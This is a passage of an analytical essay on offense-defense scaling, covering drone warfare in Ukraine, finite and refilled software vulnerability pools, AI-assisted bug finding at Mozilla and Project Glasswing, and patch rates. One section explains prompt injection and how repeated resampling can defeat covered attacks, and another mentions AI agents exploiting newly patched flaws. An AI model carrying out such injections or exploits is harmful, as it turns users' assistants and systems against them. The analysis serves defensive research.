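Unlike the warship, a country has thousands of targets, and the defender has to decide which to protect before it knows where the attack will come. As in the invasion model, the attacker can look for the thinly defended ones.

About 10 percent of the drones Ukraine sends to attack Russia reach their targets, according to research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, summarized in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. RUSI's researchers say that Russia has too many scattered targets to defend them all, and that Ukraine has become better at finding those without air defenses. Ukraine often picks sites with flammable or sensitive materials, where a few drones can set off much greater damage. The sites Russia has chosen to protect are hard to hit.

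Those observations fit two of the conditions for OD-scaling quite well. Ukraine exploits gaps, and good coverage makes a site hard to attack. With enough air defenses Russia could in principle close the gaps, and the number of important sites grows much more slowly than the number of drones. But some drones still get through to a well-covered site. If defenses stop 95 percent of the drones sent against each site, a large enough attack on one refinery will succeed even after every refinery has the best available defense. The curve may therefore fall while the defender fills the gaps, then rise again once all sites have full coverage, because the missile formula then applies at each site.

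Official totals don't show whether Russia is approaching that point. Its defense ministry said Russia destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, but it doesn't publish how many hit, and Owl Insight considers the figures almost certainly heavily manipulated.

### Drones and the ground front

The invasion model and the older research on troops and space suggest that an attack fails once the defender covers the whole front densely enough. Drones could provide that coverage with far fewer soldiers, since one operator can watch and strike across ground that once took many people to hold. Drones are used in large numbers in Ukraine, where the defense ministry reports that its forces neutralized more than 43,000 short-range Russian drones in October 2026 alone, and bne IntelliNews describes a "drone-dense kill zone" near the front.

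In the model, the defender needs an army of *M* × *N* ÷ *B* to stop every attack, and drones plausibly change both *B* and *M*. They make troops advancing in the open easier to find and hit, which raises the breakthrough ratio, *B*. They also make concentrated troops a better target, which lowers *M*, the limit on how many can usefully fight in one place. If drones doubled *B* and halved *M*, the defender would need an army only a quarter as large. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, similarly argues that cheap drones challenge the traditional principle of concentrating forces, though not in terms of offense and defense.

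Ukraine's use of robots to carry supplies gives some idea of how dangerous movement near the front has become. Ground robots handle 50 to 80 percent of its frontline logistics, depending on the weather and the sector, according to Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly Edition 11*. Ukraine aimed to contract 25,000 of these robots in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, and wants them to take over all frontline logistics.

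This is evidence that the front is dense, but weaker evidence that density favors the defender. These robots mostly replace people who supply soldiers holding positions, so the attacker's drones make defense harder too. In the 1991 model by Biddle and his colleagues, small armies held out by keeping reserves back and moving them to the point of attack. If drones can hit those reserves on the road, a thin line becomes harder to hold. Russia has also begun to use long-range drones at the front, where Kyiv Dialogue says they are harder to intercept and can do more damage.

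The front has not frozen completely either. Welsch writes that Ukraine turned its lead in drone technology into local territorial gains in 2026. CSIS's *Operational Fires in the Age of Punishment* describes a front of human wave attacks, artillery and thousands of small drones, with Russia's long-range strikes largely disconnected from its army's aims on the ground. Slow movement and heavy losses could result from defensive saturation, but also from poor coordination by the attacker, mines, artillery or exhausted infantry. Comparing sectors with similar troops but different densities of drones would separate these explanations better than looking at the front as a whole.

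### The argument over mass

Many people expected drones to favor attack before much evidence existed. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues objected that most writers on new military technologies had assumed an offensive advantage without investigating it. Their subtitle, "Offensive Myths and Defensive Realities", gives their own view. The title refers to the old belief that the bomber will always get through. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* also rejects that belief and argues that air warfare has mostly favored the defender since radar arrived in the early 1940s.

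Interception rates of around 90 percent for conventional drones support this side, at least on whether a given drone reaches its target. But cheap drones can be worth launching even when nine in ten fail, and Russia has kept launching thousands a month.

The argument that attackers will gain an advantage depends on the number of weapons they can use. Paul Scharre, the analyst who imagined swarms of billions of drones, argued that quantity could replace quality and overwhelm a target's defenses. Davis expects production of cheap, accurate weapons to accelerate, partly through Jevons's paradox, the tendency for total use of something to rise when it becomes cheaper to use. Davis also uses the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. In their simplest form, the defender stops a fixed number of incoming missiles and the rest get through. If the defender can stop 80 missiles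 and the attacker fires 100, 20 get through. If both sides become ten times larger, 200 out of 1,000 get through. But if the defender can stop as many missiles as the attacker fires, none get through at either scale.

In both the salvo equations and the missile formula, mass helps an attacker whom the defense can't fully stop. The two models differ on whether a defender who keeps pace can ever stop everything. Real defenses probably fall between the two, since a battery can handle only so many targets and misses some of those.

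These analyses partly measure different things. Defense does well when measured by the share of drones that get past it. But the number that get through is a better measure of how much damage a country can inflict with a growing stock of drones. Even a small share of a very large attack may be enough to seriously damage a power grid with a few critical substations.

### How much autonomy the weapons have

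Most of this fighting is less autonomous than the word "swarm" suggests. CSIS uses the word for Shahed drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind drones that coordinate their movements, which is much more demanding.

People still fly many of the weapons. Pilots steer the small first-person-view drones at the front by the image from the drone's camera. Ukraine's interceptor drones also have human operators, and Welsch reports that better data links increasingly let them work far from the coast or the front line. Pilots have trouble navigating over open water because it has no landmarks, especially in fog. Russia equips its long-range drones with antennas that resist jamming, which suggests that they still depend on satellite navigation. Defenders use some automated gun turrets, but the air war so far has been a contest of mass production and human operators,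 with only partial automation, so it hasn't tested whether a coordinated counter-swarm can saturate the air around a target.

More autonomy would increase the number of weapons each side can use at once. Up to 50 drones sometimes arrive over the Black Sea within 30 seconds. If each interceptor needs its own pilot, the defender needs 50 pilots ready, however many interceptors it has in storage. Software that let one person direct ten interceptors would cut that to five, and it could reassign interceptors to the surviving drones faster than a group of pilots could.

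Autonomy would also help the attacker by making drones harder to jam. Jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot or from navigation satellites, and a drone that can find its own way and recognize its target needs neither. Defenders could lose one of the few defenses that can affect many drones at once without using up an interceptor for each. They would then depend more on guns, lasers and interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's question about filling the air with defending drones would matter more.

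## Whether software runs out of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win the search for software flaws in the long run because a program contains a limited number of them. A defender who finds and fixes them all has reached defensive saturation, and attackers have nothing left to discover. After an AI model helped Mozilla's engineers fix hundreds of flaws in a single release of the Firefox browser, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) declared that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. But defenders may still fail to do so if developers keep adding flaws, or if the last ones are much harder to find than the first.

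### Closed and refilled pools

The zero-day model assumes a closed pool, with the same flaws from start to finish. Most software in use has a refilled pool, because new code, updates to borrowed components and changes in configuration all bring in flaws. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models a company's connected systems and writes the change in each system's pool as

change in *U* = flaws introduced − flaws discovered − flaws removed undiscovered

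where *U* is the number of flaws that nobody has found yet. The last term covers flaws that disappear without anyone noticing them, for example when a company rewrites or retires a program. The pool shrinks whenever discovery and removal together outpace the arrival of new flaws. (A flaw leaves this pool when someone discovers it, even if the repair comes much later.)

A program eventually runs out of flaws if developers add no new ones. If they keep adding them, it doesn't run out, because searchers find fewer flaws as fewer remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, developers add 25 a month, and searchers find 2.5 percent of the undiscovered flaws each month, or 25 at first. Then better tools let them find 25 percent a month. They find 250 flaws in the first month, 65 in the seventh and 32 in the thirteenth. The monthly count eventually returns to 25, the same as before the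 better tools, although the number of undiscovered flaws has fallen from 1,000 to 100.

Attackers search the same pool of flaws as defenders. Suppose both sides find any given flaw at the same monthly rate, and the defender immediately fixes whatever it finds. Developers still add 25 flaws a month, and 2 percent of flaws vanish each month as old code goes out of use. The attacker's stock of zero-days then settles at the levels below. These figures come from extending Faghani's equation and do not appear in the paper.

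| Monthly rate at which each side finds a given flaw | Zero-days the attacker holds at any time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 |
| 0.5% | 167 |
| 1.4% | 214 |
| 10% | 95 |
| 50% | 24 |

Even if software never runs out of flaws, growing investment can produce OD-scaling, in which attackers benefit first and defenders benefit later. When both sides search very little, much of the code goes out of use before an attacker finds its flaws. When both search hard, the attacker still finds half of the flaws first, but the defender soon finds them too, so each zero-day lasts only a short time.

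A constant inflow of new flaws therefore doesn't overturn Garfinkel and Dafoe's conclusion. But to keep the attacker's average stock below one zero-day, the defender in this example has to find the typical new flaw within about two and a half days. If the inflow grows in proportion to both sides' search rates, the attacker's stock levels off instead of falling.

Some software does have a fixed set of flaws, but often in cases where that helps defenders least. A device that no longer receives updates gains no new flaws from them, but nobody fixes the old ones either.

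### Old code in OpenBSD and Firefox

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter separated the two kinds of pool in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the OpenBSD operating system. They traced the flaws reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions back to the code that contained them. The code that predated the first version they studied and had not changed since formed a closed pool. It made up 61 percent of the lines in the latest version, and 62 percent of the reported flaws were already in the first version studied.

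Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time, but the decline was slow. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study period began, even though the system's developers were known for auditing their code. Reports can also fall because people lose interest in looking, so the decline doesn't directly measure how many flaws remain.

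Twenty years later, AI models provided a much harder test. Mozilla had long paid outsiders to report bugs in Firefox and searched for them itself with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on the browser and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, 22 of them about security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla fixed those flaws in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 more flaws that Mozilla had found with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

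That is twelve times as many, in a program that a capable model had just examined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes two of them, a 15-year-old bug in the code for a minor page element and a 20-year-old one in the code that transforms XML documents. Fuzzers and human experts had missed both, so years without a reported bug are poor evidence that old code has none.

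The comparison between the two models isn't a controlled experiment. After the first batch of reports, Mozilla built its own harness, a program that points a model at a file, lets it write and run test cases, and discards suspected flaws that it can't reproduce. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, and even with Opus 4.6 it found what it calls an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities. Some of the jump from 22 to 271 must therefore come from better tooling and more computing, although Mozilla reports that each model upgrade made the whole pipeline more effective.

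#### The later releases

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) lists Mozilla's monthly flaw totals for 2026: 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April total consists of 271 flaws from the one scan, 41 reported by outsiders and 111 that Mozilla found in other ways. About a third of those 111 came from older techniques such as fuzzing.

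If software were running out of flaws, the counts should have fallen since then. Judging by three headlines from the autumn, they seem to have risen. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) covered the two browsers' updates at the start of September. *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) followed at the end of that month, and *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) in late October, with 167 of the fixes in Firefox 159.

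Much of that apparent rise could come from a change in how Mozilla reports bugs. Mozilla used to group many bugs it found internally under a single CVE, an entry in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities. Three such entries in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, and Mozilla was still grouping bugs when it released Firefox 151 (Mozilla, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each bug, and they warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Firefox has also followed a faster release cycle since September, so each release covers less time.

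The fairest comparison is probably between the 167 fixes in Firefox 159 and the 316 or more bugs fixed in Firefox 150. On that basis the number per release has fallen by about half since the peak, but it is still several times what Mozilla used to fix in a whole month. The severity of the flaws has hardly changed:

| Mozilla's rating | Firefox 150, found with Mythos Preview | Firefox 159, all fixes |
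|---|---|---|
| High | 180 (66%) | 108 (65%) |
| Moderate | 80 (30%) | 52 (31%) |
| Low | 11 (4%) | 7 (4%) |

The Firefox 159 figures in Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, show no sign that searchers have run out of serious flaws and are finding only trivial ones. But Mozilla rates most bugs by the kind of crash they cause, without building an attack to test whether they are exploitable, so the ratings may be too coarse to show such a change.

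These counts depend on both how many flaws are left and how good the tools are at finding them. Mozilla keeps using the most capable models it can get, so a steady count could mean that many flaws remain, that developers keep adding new ones, or that better models are finding a larger share of a shrinking number. A cleaner test would be to run the same model, with the same budget, on the same old code before and after the fixes, and then repeat this with a stronger model.

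#### Whether the last flaws are within reach

Mozilla's confidence rests partly on the models having found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have discovered. Mozilla also argues that Firefox's complexity is limited because its designers built it in parts that people can reason about. This is a sensible argument against an endless supply of flaws that people could never find. It is weaker evidence that the supply is nearly exhausted, since the results would not include flaws that neither people nor current models can find. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet reached the end of the supply.

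Firefox's design makes the task easier than it looks from the raw numbers. The browser runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that is supposed to contain any damage. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it, so defenders don't have to eliminate both kinds of flaw. If they removed every way out of the sandbox, most flaws in the code that displays web pages would be far less useful to an attacker, even if hundreds remained.

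### Slowing the inflow

Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as it enters the shared source code. That code is public, so attackers can read the change just as early, but Mozilla can fix a flaw before it reaches users in a release. In Faghani's equation, such fixes reduce the number of flaws introduced into the released program.

AI also writes code, which can add new flaws. In the OpenBSD study, the code that each version added or changed had at most 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines. At that density, a million new lines would contain about 33 flaws. If AI tools triple the amount of new code and the density stays the same, the number rises to 99. A scan that catches 80 percent of them before release would cut it to about 20, fewer than in the original million lines. Whether new code adds more flaws than before therefore depends on whether checking improves as fast as code writing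 does.

Mozilla warns that AI-assisted development could produce programs too complex for people to understand, in which the complexity of bugs grows at least as fast as the ability to find them. Its argument that flaws are finite and findable depends on people still being able to understand the code, which Mozilla calls essential for browsers and operating systems.

Developers can also rule out whole classes of flaw. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using, or uses memory it has already released. These errors account for about two thirds of the CVE records that Anthropic had published from its searches of open-source software by November 2026. The list also includes flaws that Rust would do little to prevent, such as several in the encryption library wolfSSL that allow forged certificates or signatures.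 One memory error on the list is in a Rust source file, which is possible because Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks.

Rewriting old code is expensive. Mozilla helped lead the adoption of Rust, but says it can't stop everything to replace decades of C++. For most large programs, then, switching to a safer language slows the introduction of new flaws well before it reduces the number of old ones.

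Formal verification goes further by having a computer check a mathematical proof that the code has a property its programmers specified. For the properties proven, this is as close to saturation as software gets, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. But a proof that a program never misuses memory doesn't show that it rejects forged certificates. Someone has to think of that requirement and state it correctly. Each update also needs a new or repaired proof to keep the guarantee.

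Design changes that take less work can have a similar effect. Researchers had found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox that relied on tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing these flaws one at a time, which also removed flaws that nobody had yet found. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw many attempts at this kind of escape that the change had blocked.

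### Estimating the pool from overlap

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, but two searches of the same program give a rough estimate. Suppose two independent teams find 100 flaws each and have five in common. The second team found five of the first team's 100, or 5 percent. If that is also its success rate for flaws in general, its 100 finds are 5 percent of the pool, which therefore holds about 2,000. In general,

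estimated pool = (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ shared finds

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. With only five shared finds, the estimate is imprecise. Luck could easily have made the overlap three or eight, which would put the pool at about 3,300 or 1,250.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the teams search independently. Suppose the program has 10,000 flaws, but both teams use similar methods that can detect only 2,000 of them. They will still share about five finds, and the formula will still give 2,000, which is only the number of flaws their methods can detect. Teams with similar methods therefore tend to underestimate how many flaws are left. If the teams instead split the program between them, they will share too few finds and overestimate the number.

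Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery and got different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile's vulnerabilities within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent.

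The studies sampled different flaws. RAND's came from a private group that had turned them into working exploits and had good reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr, Schneier and Morris used vendors' records of flaws in popular products, where many people search at once, often for rewards. RAND's lower figure is probably the better guide to the flaws a skilled attacker keeps secret, and the higher figure to those that ordinary bug hunters find.

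The gap greatly changes any estimate of the pool. If outsiders find 500 flaws a year in a program, a 5.7 percent chance of rediscovery implies a pool of about 8,800, while a rate of 15 to 20 percent implies 2,500 to 3,300. The higher rate also weakens Rescorla's case against hunting for flaws.

Neither rate is fixed. The rediscovery rate rises as people search harder, even if the number of flaws stays the same, so figures from before AI-assisted searching may now be much too low.

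### When everyone searches with the same models

The 2017 studies mostly covered people and the tools they had built. If attackers and defenders now use the same few AI models to read the same code, the flaws they find may overlap much more. In the zero-day model, a larger overlap helps the defender.

Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to search widely used open-source software for flaws, and its public ledger appears to offer data on whether they run out. By November 2, 2026, it had 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had not reviewed most of them, and developers had fixed only a small fraction. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, counts 1,654 findings marked as duplicates, or 4.4 percent of the candidates. VulnCheck read this as a sign that other people were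 finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited.

The figure doesn't support that reading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. It separately handles bugs that maintainers already knew about. The percentage also uses the wrong base. Only the 7,349 findings with a ledger entry can be marked as duplicates, so the share is about 22.5 percent. VulnCheck's count rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, but Anthropic says it had gone through its reported findings and marked the repeats, so the jump is weak evidence of how quickly anyone rediscovers flaws.

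A share of 22.5 percent suggests that related models often return to the same bug, though this is uncertain because one programming mistake can cause several crashes, and a single search may list each as a separate finding. The overlap formula also can't turn the share into an estimate of the pool, because Anthropic's runs weren't independent and the flaws it has reported come from 680 projects, each with its own pool.

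Scattered evidence suggests that outsiders do rediscover some of the same flaws. In an earlier post on the ledger, VulnCheck noted several flaws that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. It also described an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE, another security company, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Walton (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley on "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who use language models on his projects. With so many people using similar tools on the same programs, some are likely to find the same flaws, but these examples don't show how often that happens.

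The Firefox results show the limit of this protection. Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, which Opus 4.6 had recently searched, so a defender with last year's model may find few of the same flaws as an attacker with this year's. Suppose a model can detect 600 of a program's 1,000 flaws, and the defender uses it to find and fix all 600. An attacker with the same model finds none. If a new model can detect 900 of the original 1,000, whoever runs it first can find 300 more. Mozilla got to use Mythos Preview before most attackers could, which may have helped it more than any natural overlap between the flaws it found and those attackers would find.

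Defenders who all rely on one model will also miss the same flaws, leaving those flaws to an attacker with a different method. The defenders will repeatedly find the same flaws as one another, which makes it look as though few remain when they have only exhausted the ones their model can detect.

### Prompt injection and the endless list

Some systems may have too many flaws to find and fix them all by ordinary means. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI assistant will read, such as a web page or an email, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. Any text that works this way counts as a "flaw" in the zero-day model.

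As Majumdar and Chavan proved, a defender whose repairs work and last will, with probability 1, eventually cover every attack on a fixed, finite list. If the chance of discovering each open attack is at least *ε* in every round, the expected time to cover *N* attacks is at most

*N* ÷ *ε* rounds

With 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance, the limit is 100,000 rounds. This is very loose, and a tighter limit in the same proof is about 790 rounds.

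If text has a maximum length, the number of possible text-based attacks is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^100 possible texts that are only 20 fragments long. Nearly all are harmless gibberish, but an attacker can reword a successful prompt in a huge number of ways.

The sharper limit grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so a large *N* is less of an obstacle than a small *ε*. A defender who discovers at most *k* attacks in a round can't have a better than *k*/*N* chance of discovering each of *N* open attacks. For a list of this size, that chance is practically zero. The theorem still holds, but a defender who blocks one wording at a time would need longer than the age of the universe to get through the list.

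A defender can cover every attack much sooner if each repair works against a whole family of similar attacks. Majumdar and Chavan give formulas for a defender who tests one random attack per round. With 1,000 attacks and a separate repair for each, covering them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 100 families of ten and each repair covers a family, it takes about 519. The time then depends much more on the number of underlying weaknesses than on the number of attacks. Nobody knows how many such weaknesses a language model has, or whether repairs generalize this neatly.

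The list of possible attacks can also grow, because longer conversations, new tools and access to more documents make new ones possible. The defender may then never have all of them covered at once. Suppose one new attack becomes possible each round, and the defender has a 1 percent chance per round of finding each open attack. The defender eventually closes every attack, but about 100 are open at any given time.

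Two of the theorem's assumptions are also harder to meet for a language model than for a browser. One is that repairs last. Majumdar and Chavan cite research showing that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training. They suggest testing every update against a growing collection of past attacks, along with harmless requests that it must not block, since a filter that rejected everything would pass a test of attacks alone.

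The other assumption is that a covered attack fails. Language models behave partly at random, so Majumdar and Chavan count an attack as "covered" if the chance of a harmful result is below some threshold. If that threshold is one in 1,000, an attacker who can try the same prompt 5,000 times has a 99 percent chance of success. The attacker can then succeed even when every attack on the list is covered, so local defense superiority fails for the same reason as in phishing.

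Limiting what an assistant can do avoids both problems. If it can read web pages but can't send anything out, no hidden instruction can make it leak a user's files. Like Mozilla's decision to freeze prototypes, this removes attacks without anyone having to discover them. But people want assistants that can send messages and use tools, so each restriction makes the assistant less useful.

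## Whether finding a flaw removes it

The zero-day model meets the condition of local defense superiority only because a flaw in the model becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Real defenders still have to write a patch and install it on every machine that runs the software. Until they do, attackers can still exploit the flaw.

AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), security used to improve only as fast as people could find new flaws, and now improves only as fast as they can verify, disclose and patch them.

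### From discovery to an installed patch

Several people have to act on a suspected flaw before it stops being a danger. Someone first has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and check that no fix exists already. The finder then reports it privately to the company that makes the software or, for open-source software, to its maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. They write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, and release it. Finally, users have to install it.

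The last step can involve more than one organization. A phone contains software from many suppliers. When one of them fixes a flaw, the phone's maker has to add the fix to its own updates before any owner can install it. Willis (2025), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, calls the resulting delay the "upstream patch gap."

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the program before and after the change and work out what the new code prevents. For example, if the patch adds a limit on the length of a file name, an attacker knows to try a very long name on any machine that hasn't installed it. This comparison used to take skill and time. Language models have made it so fast that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

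Security researchers call a flaw that is already public an N-day. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of the real-world harm from cyberattacks to N-days that have been patched on only some devices. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign that exploited newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop and run exploits, got the first one working on a real target in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

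### When defenders fix only some of what they find

A small change to the zero-day formula shows how much this matters. It is an extension of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model and does not appear in their paper. Let *r* be the share of the defender's finds that it also fixes, on the machines the attacker cares about. If both sides make the same effort *D*, up to *N*, then

expected usable flaws = *D* × (1 − *rD*/*N*)

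The attacker finds *D* flaws. Each has a *D*/*N* chance of being one the defender also found, and the defender has fixed a share *r* of those. The attacker's remaining flaws are called "usable flaws" rather than zero-days because the software's makers may know about some of them.

With ten flaws, the formula gives these values:

| Effort on each side | All finds fixed (*r* = 1) | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.5 |
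|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 3.08 | 4.55 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2.52 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The curve peaks at *D* = *N*/(2*r*). When the defender fixes 80 percent of the flaws it finds, the peak comes at 6.25 instead of 5, and the attacker still has two usable flaws after both sides have found everything. When the defender fixes half, the peak comes at 10, when no flaws are left to find. So if *r* is one half or less, the balance never turns toward defense.

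Even a constant *r* is generous to the defender, because it assumes that repair grows along with search. If the defender can fix at most three of the ten flaws, however many it finds, the attacker can expect 2.1 usable flaws at effort 3, 3.5 at effort 5 and 7 at effort 10. If the defender can fix up to eight, the number falls from 2.5 at effort 5 to 1.6 at effort 8, then rises to 2 at effort 10 as both sides find flaws that the defender can't fix.

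The formula counts all flaws equally, so a defender who fixes the most dangerous half first may do much better than *r* = 0.5 suggests.

### Project Glasswing

The best public data on *r* comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on April 7, 2026. It gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model not available to the public, so they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. The first partners build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Davison (2026) reported an expansion to more organizations in June in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*.

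After a month, the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. In this search, the model produces candidate flaws and six outside security firms try to reproduce them. The firms also reassess each flaw's severity and report it to the maintainers if it is real. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead, and Anthropic sends those directly.

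#### The first results

By May 22, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the ones rated serious. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious, so the model usually identified real flaws but often overrated their severity.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Another 827 confirmed ones were waiting for Anthropic to report them. It gave three reasons for the low number of patches:

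- Most reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder publishes the details.
- Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing fixes.
- The reports were going to people who already had more than they could handle.

Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws not yet patched.

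#### The November ledger

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks findings of every severity. The May figures below are Anthropic's, as quoted on a mailing list at the time, and the November figures come from its latest update.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
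| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck reads the same data much more harshly. It counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". It also says Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but recorded only 15 more fixes.

Both comparisons are misleading. Most of the 37,966 candidates never reached a maintainer, so nobody outside Anthropic and its reviewers had a chance to fix them. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, the part of the dashboard that lists individual findings. The dashboard's own total of patched flaws is 629. Garrity (2026) noticed this mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched about 208 more flaws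 in those two months, not 15. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, which is possibly because the ledger withholds details until a flaw's disclosure window closes.

Other parts of the criticism hold up better. Garrity reports that among findings both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real. Anthropic defines that rate to include duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix, and it covers only the 6,376 findings that the outside firms reviewed.

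VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 cataloged flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and it takes this as a sign that the danger is overstated. But the project aimed to get flaws fixed before attackers used them, so the low number could also mean that the project worked.

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it weird that almost none of the flaws had patches, thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic says that publishing details before users have patches would put those users at risk. It does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, which lets anyone check later that the details haven't changed. The fingerprint shows that Anthropic recorded the finding, but not that the finding is a real flaw.

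Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replied to VulnCheck that the ledger omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. This is a fair objection to judging all of Glasswing by 217 fixes, but the partners haven't published figures that show whether they have fixed most of what they found. Both critics also have something to sell or promote, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Cornelißen runs a smaller flaw-finding service.

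On any of these counts, *r* for the open-source part of Glasswing is low. Many of the reports are recent, so 12 percent understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix. But even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them after more than five months. The true share could be higher if some of the 1,596 were duplicates or if maintainers patched more of them silently. It could be much lower, since some of the 629 patches must be for later reports. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

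#### Companies that fix their own code

Companies seem to do better at fixing flaws in their own software. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it with the model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process. Mozilla likewise needed a single release to fix the hundreds of Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

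A company that finds a flaw in its own product doesn't have to persuade an outsider that the flaw is real. It can pay engineers to fix it and, if the software runs on its own servers, install the patch itself. But the 2,100 figure counts only the flaws fixed, not all those found, so *r* can't be calculated from it, and Anthropic doesn't say how serious the fixed flaws were.

Volunteers can also fix a large share of the flaws reported to them. Cornelißen's service has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80 percent of them. Cornelißen credits careful checking before each report, and the small number of reports probably helped too.

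### What cheap discovery does to maintainers

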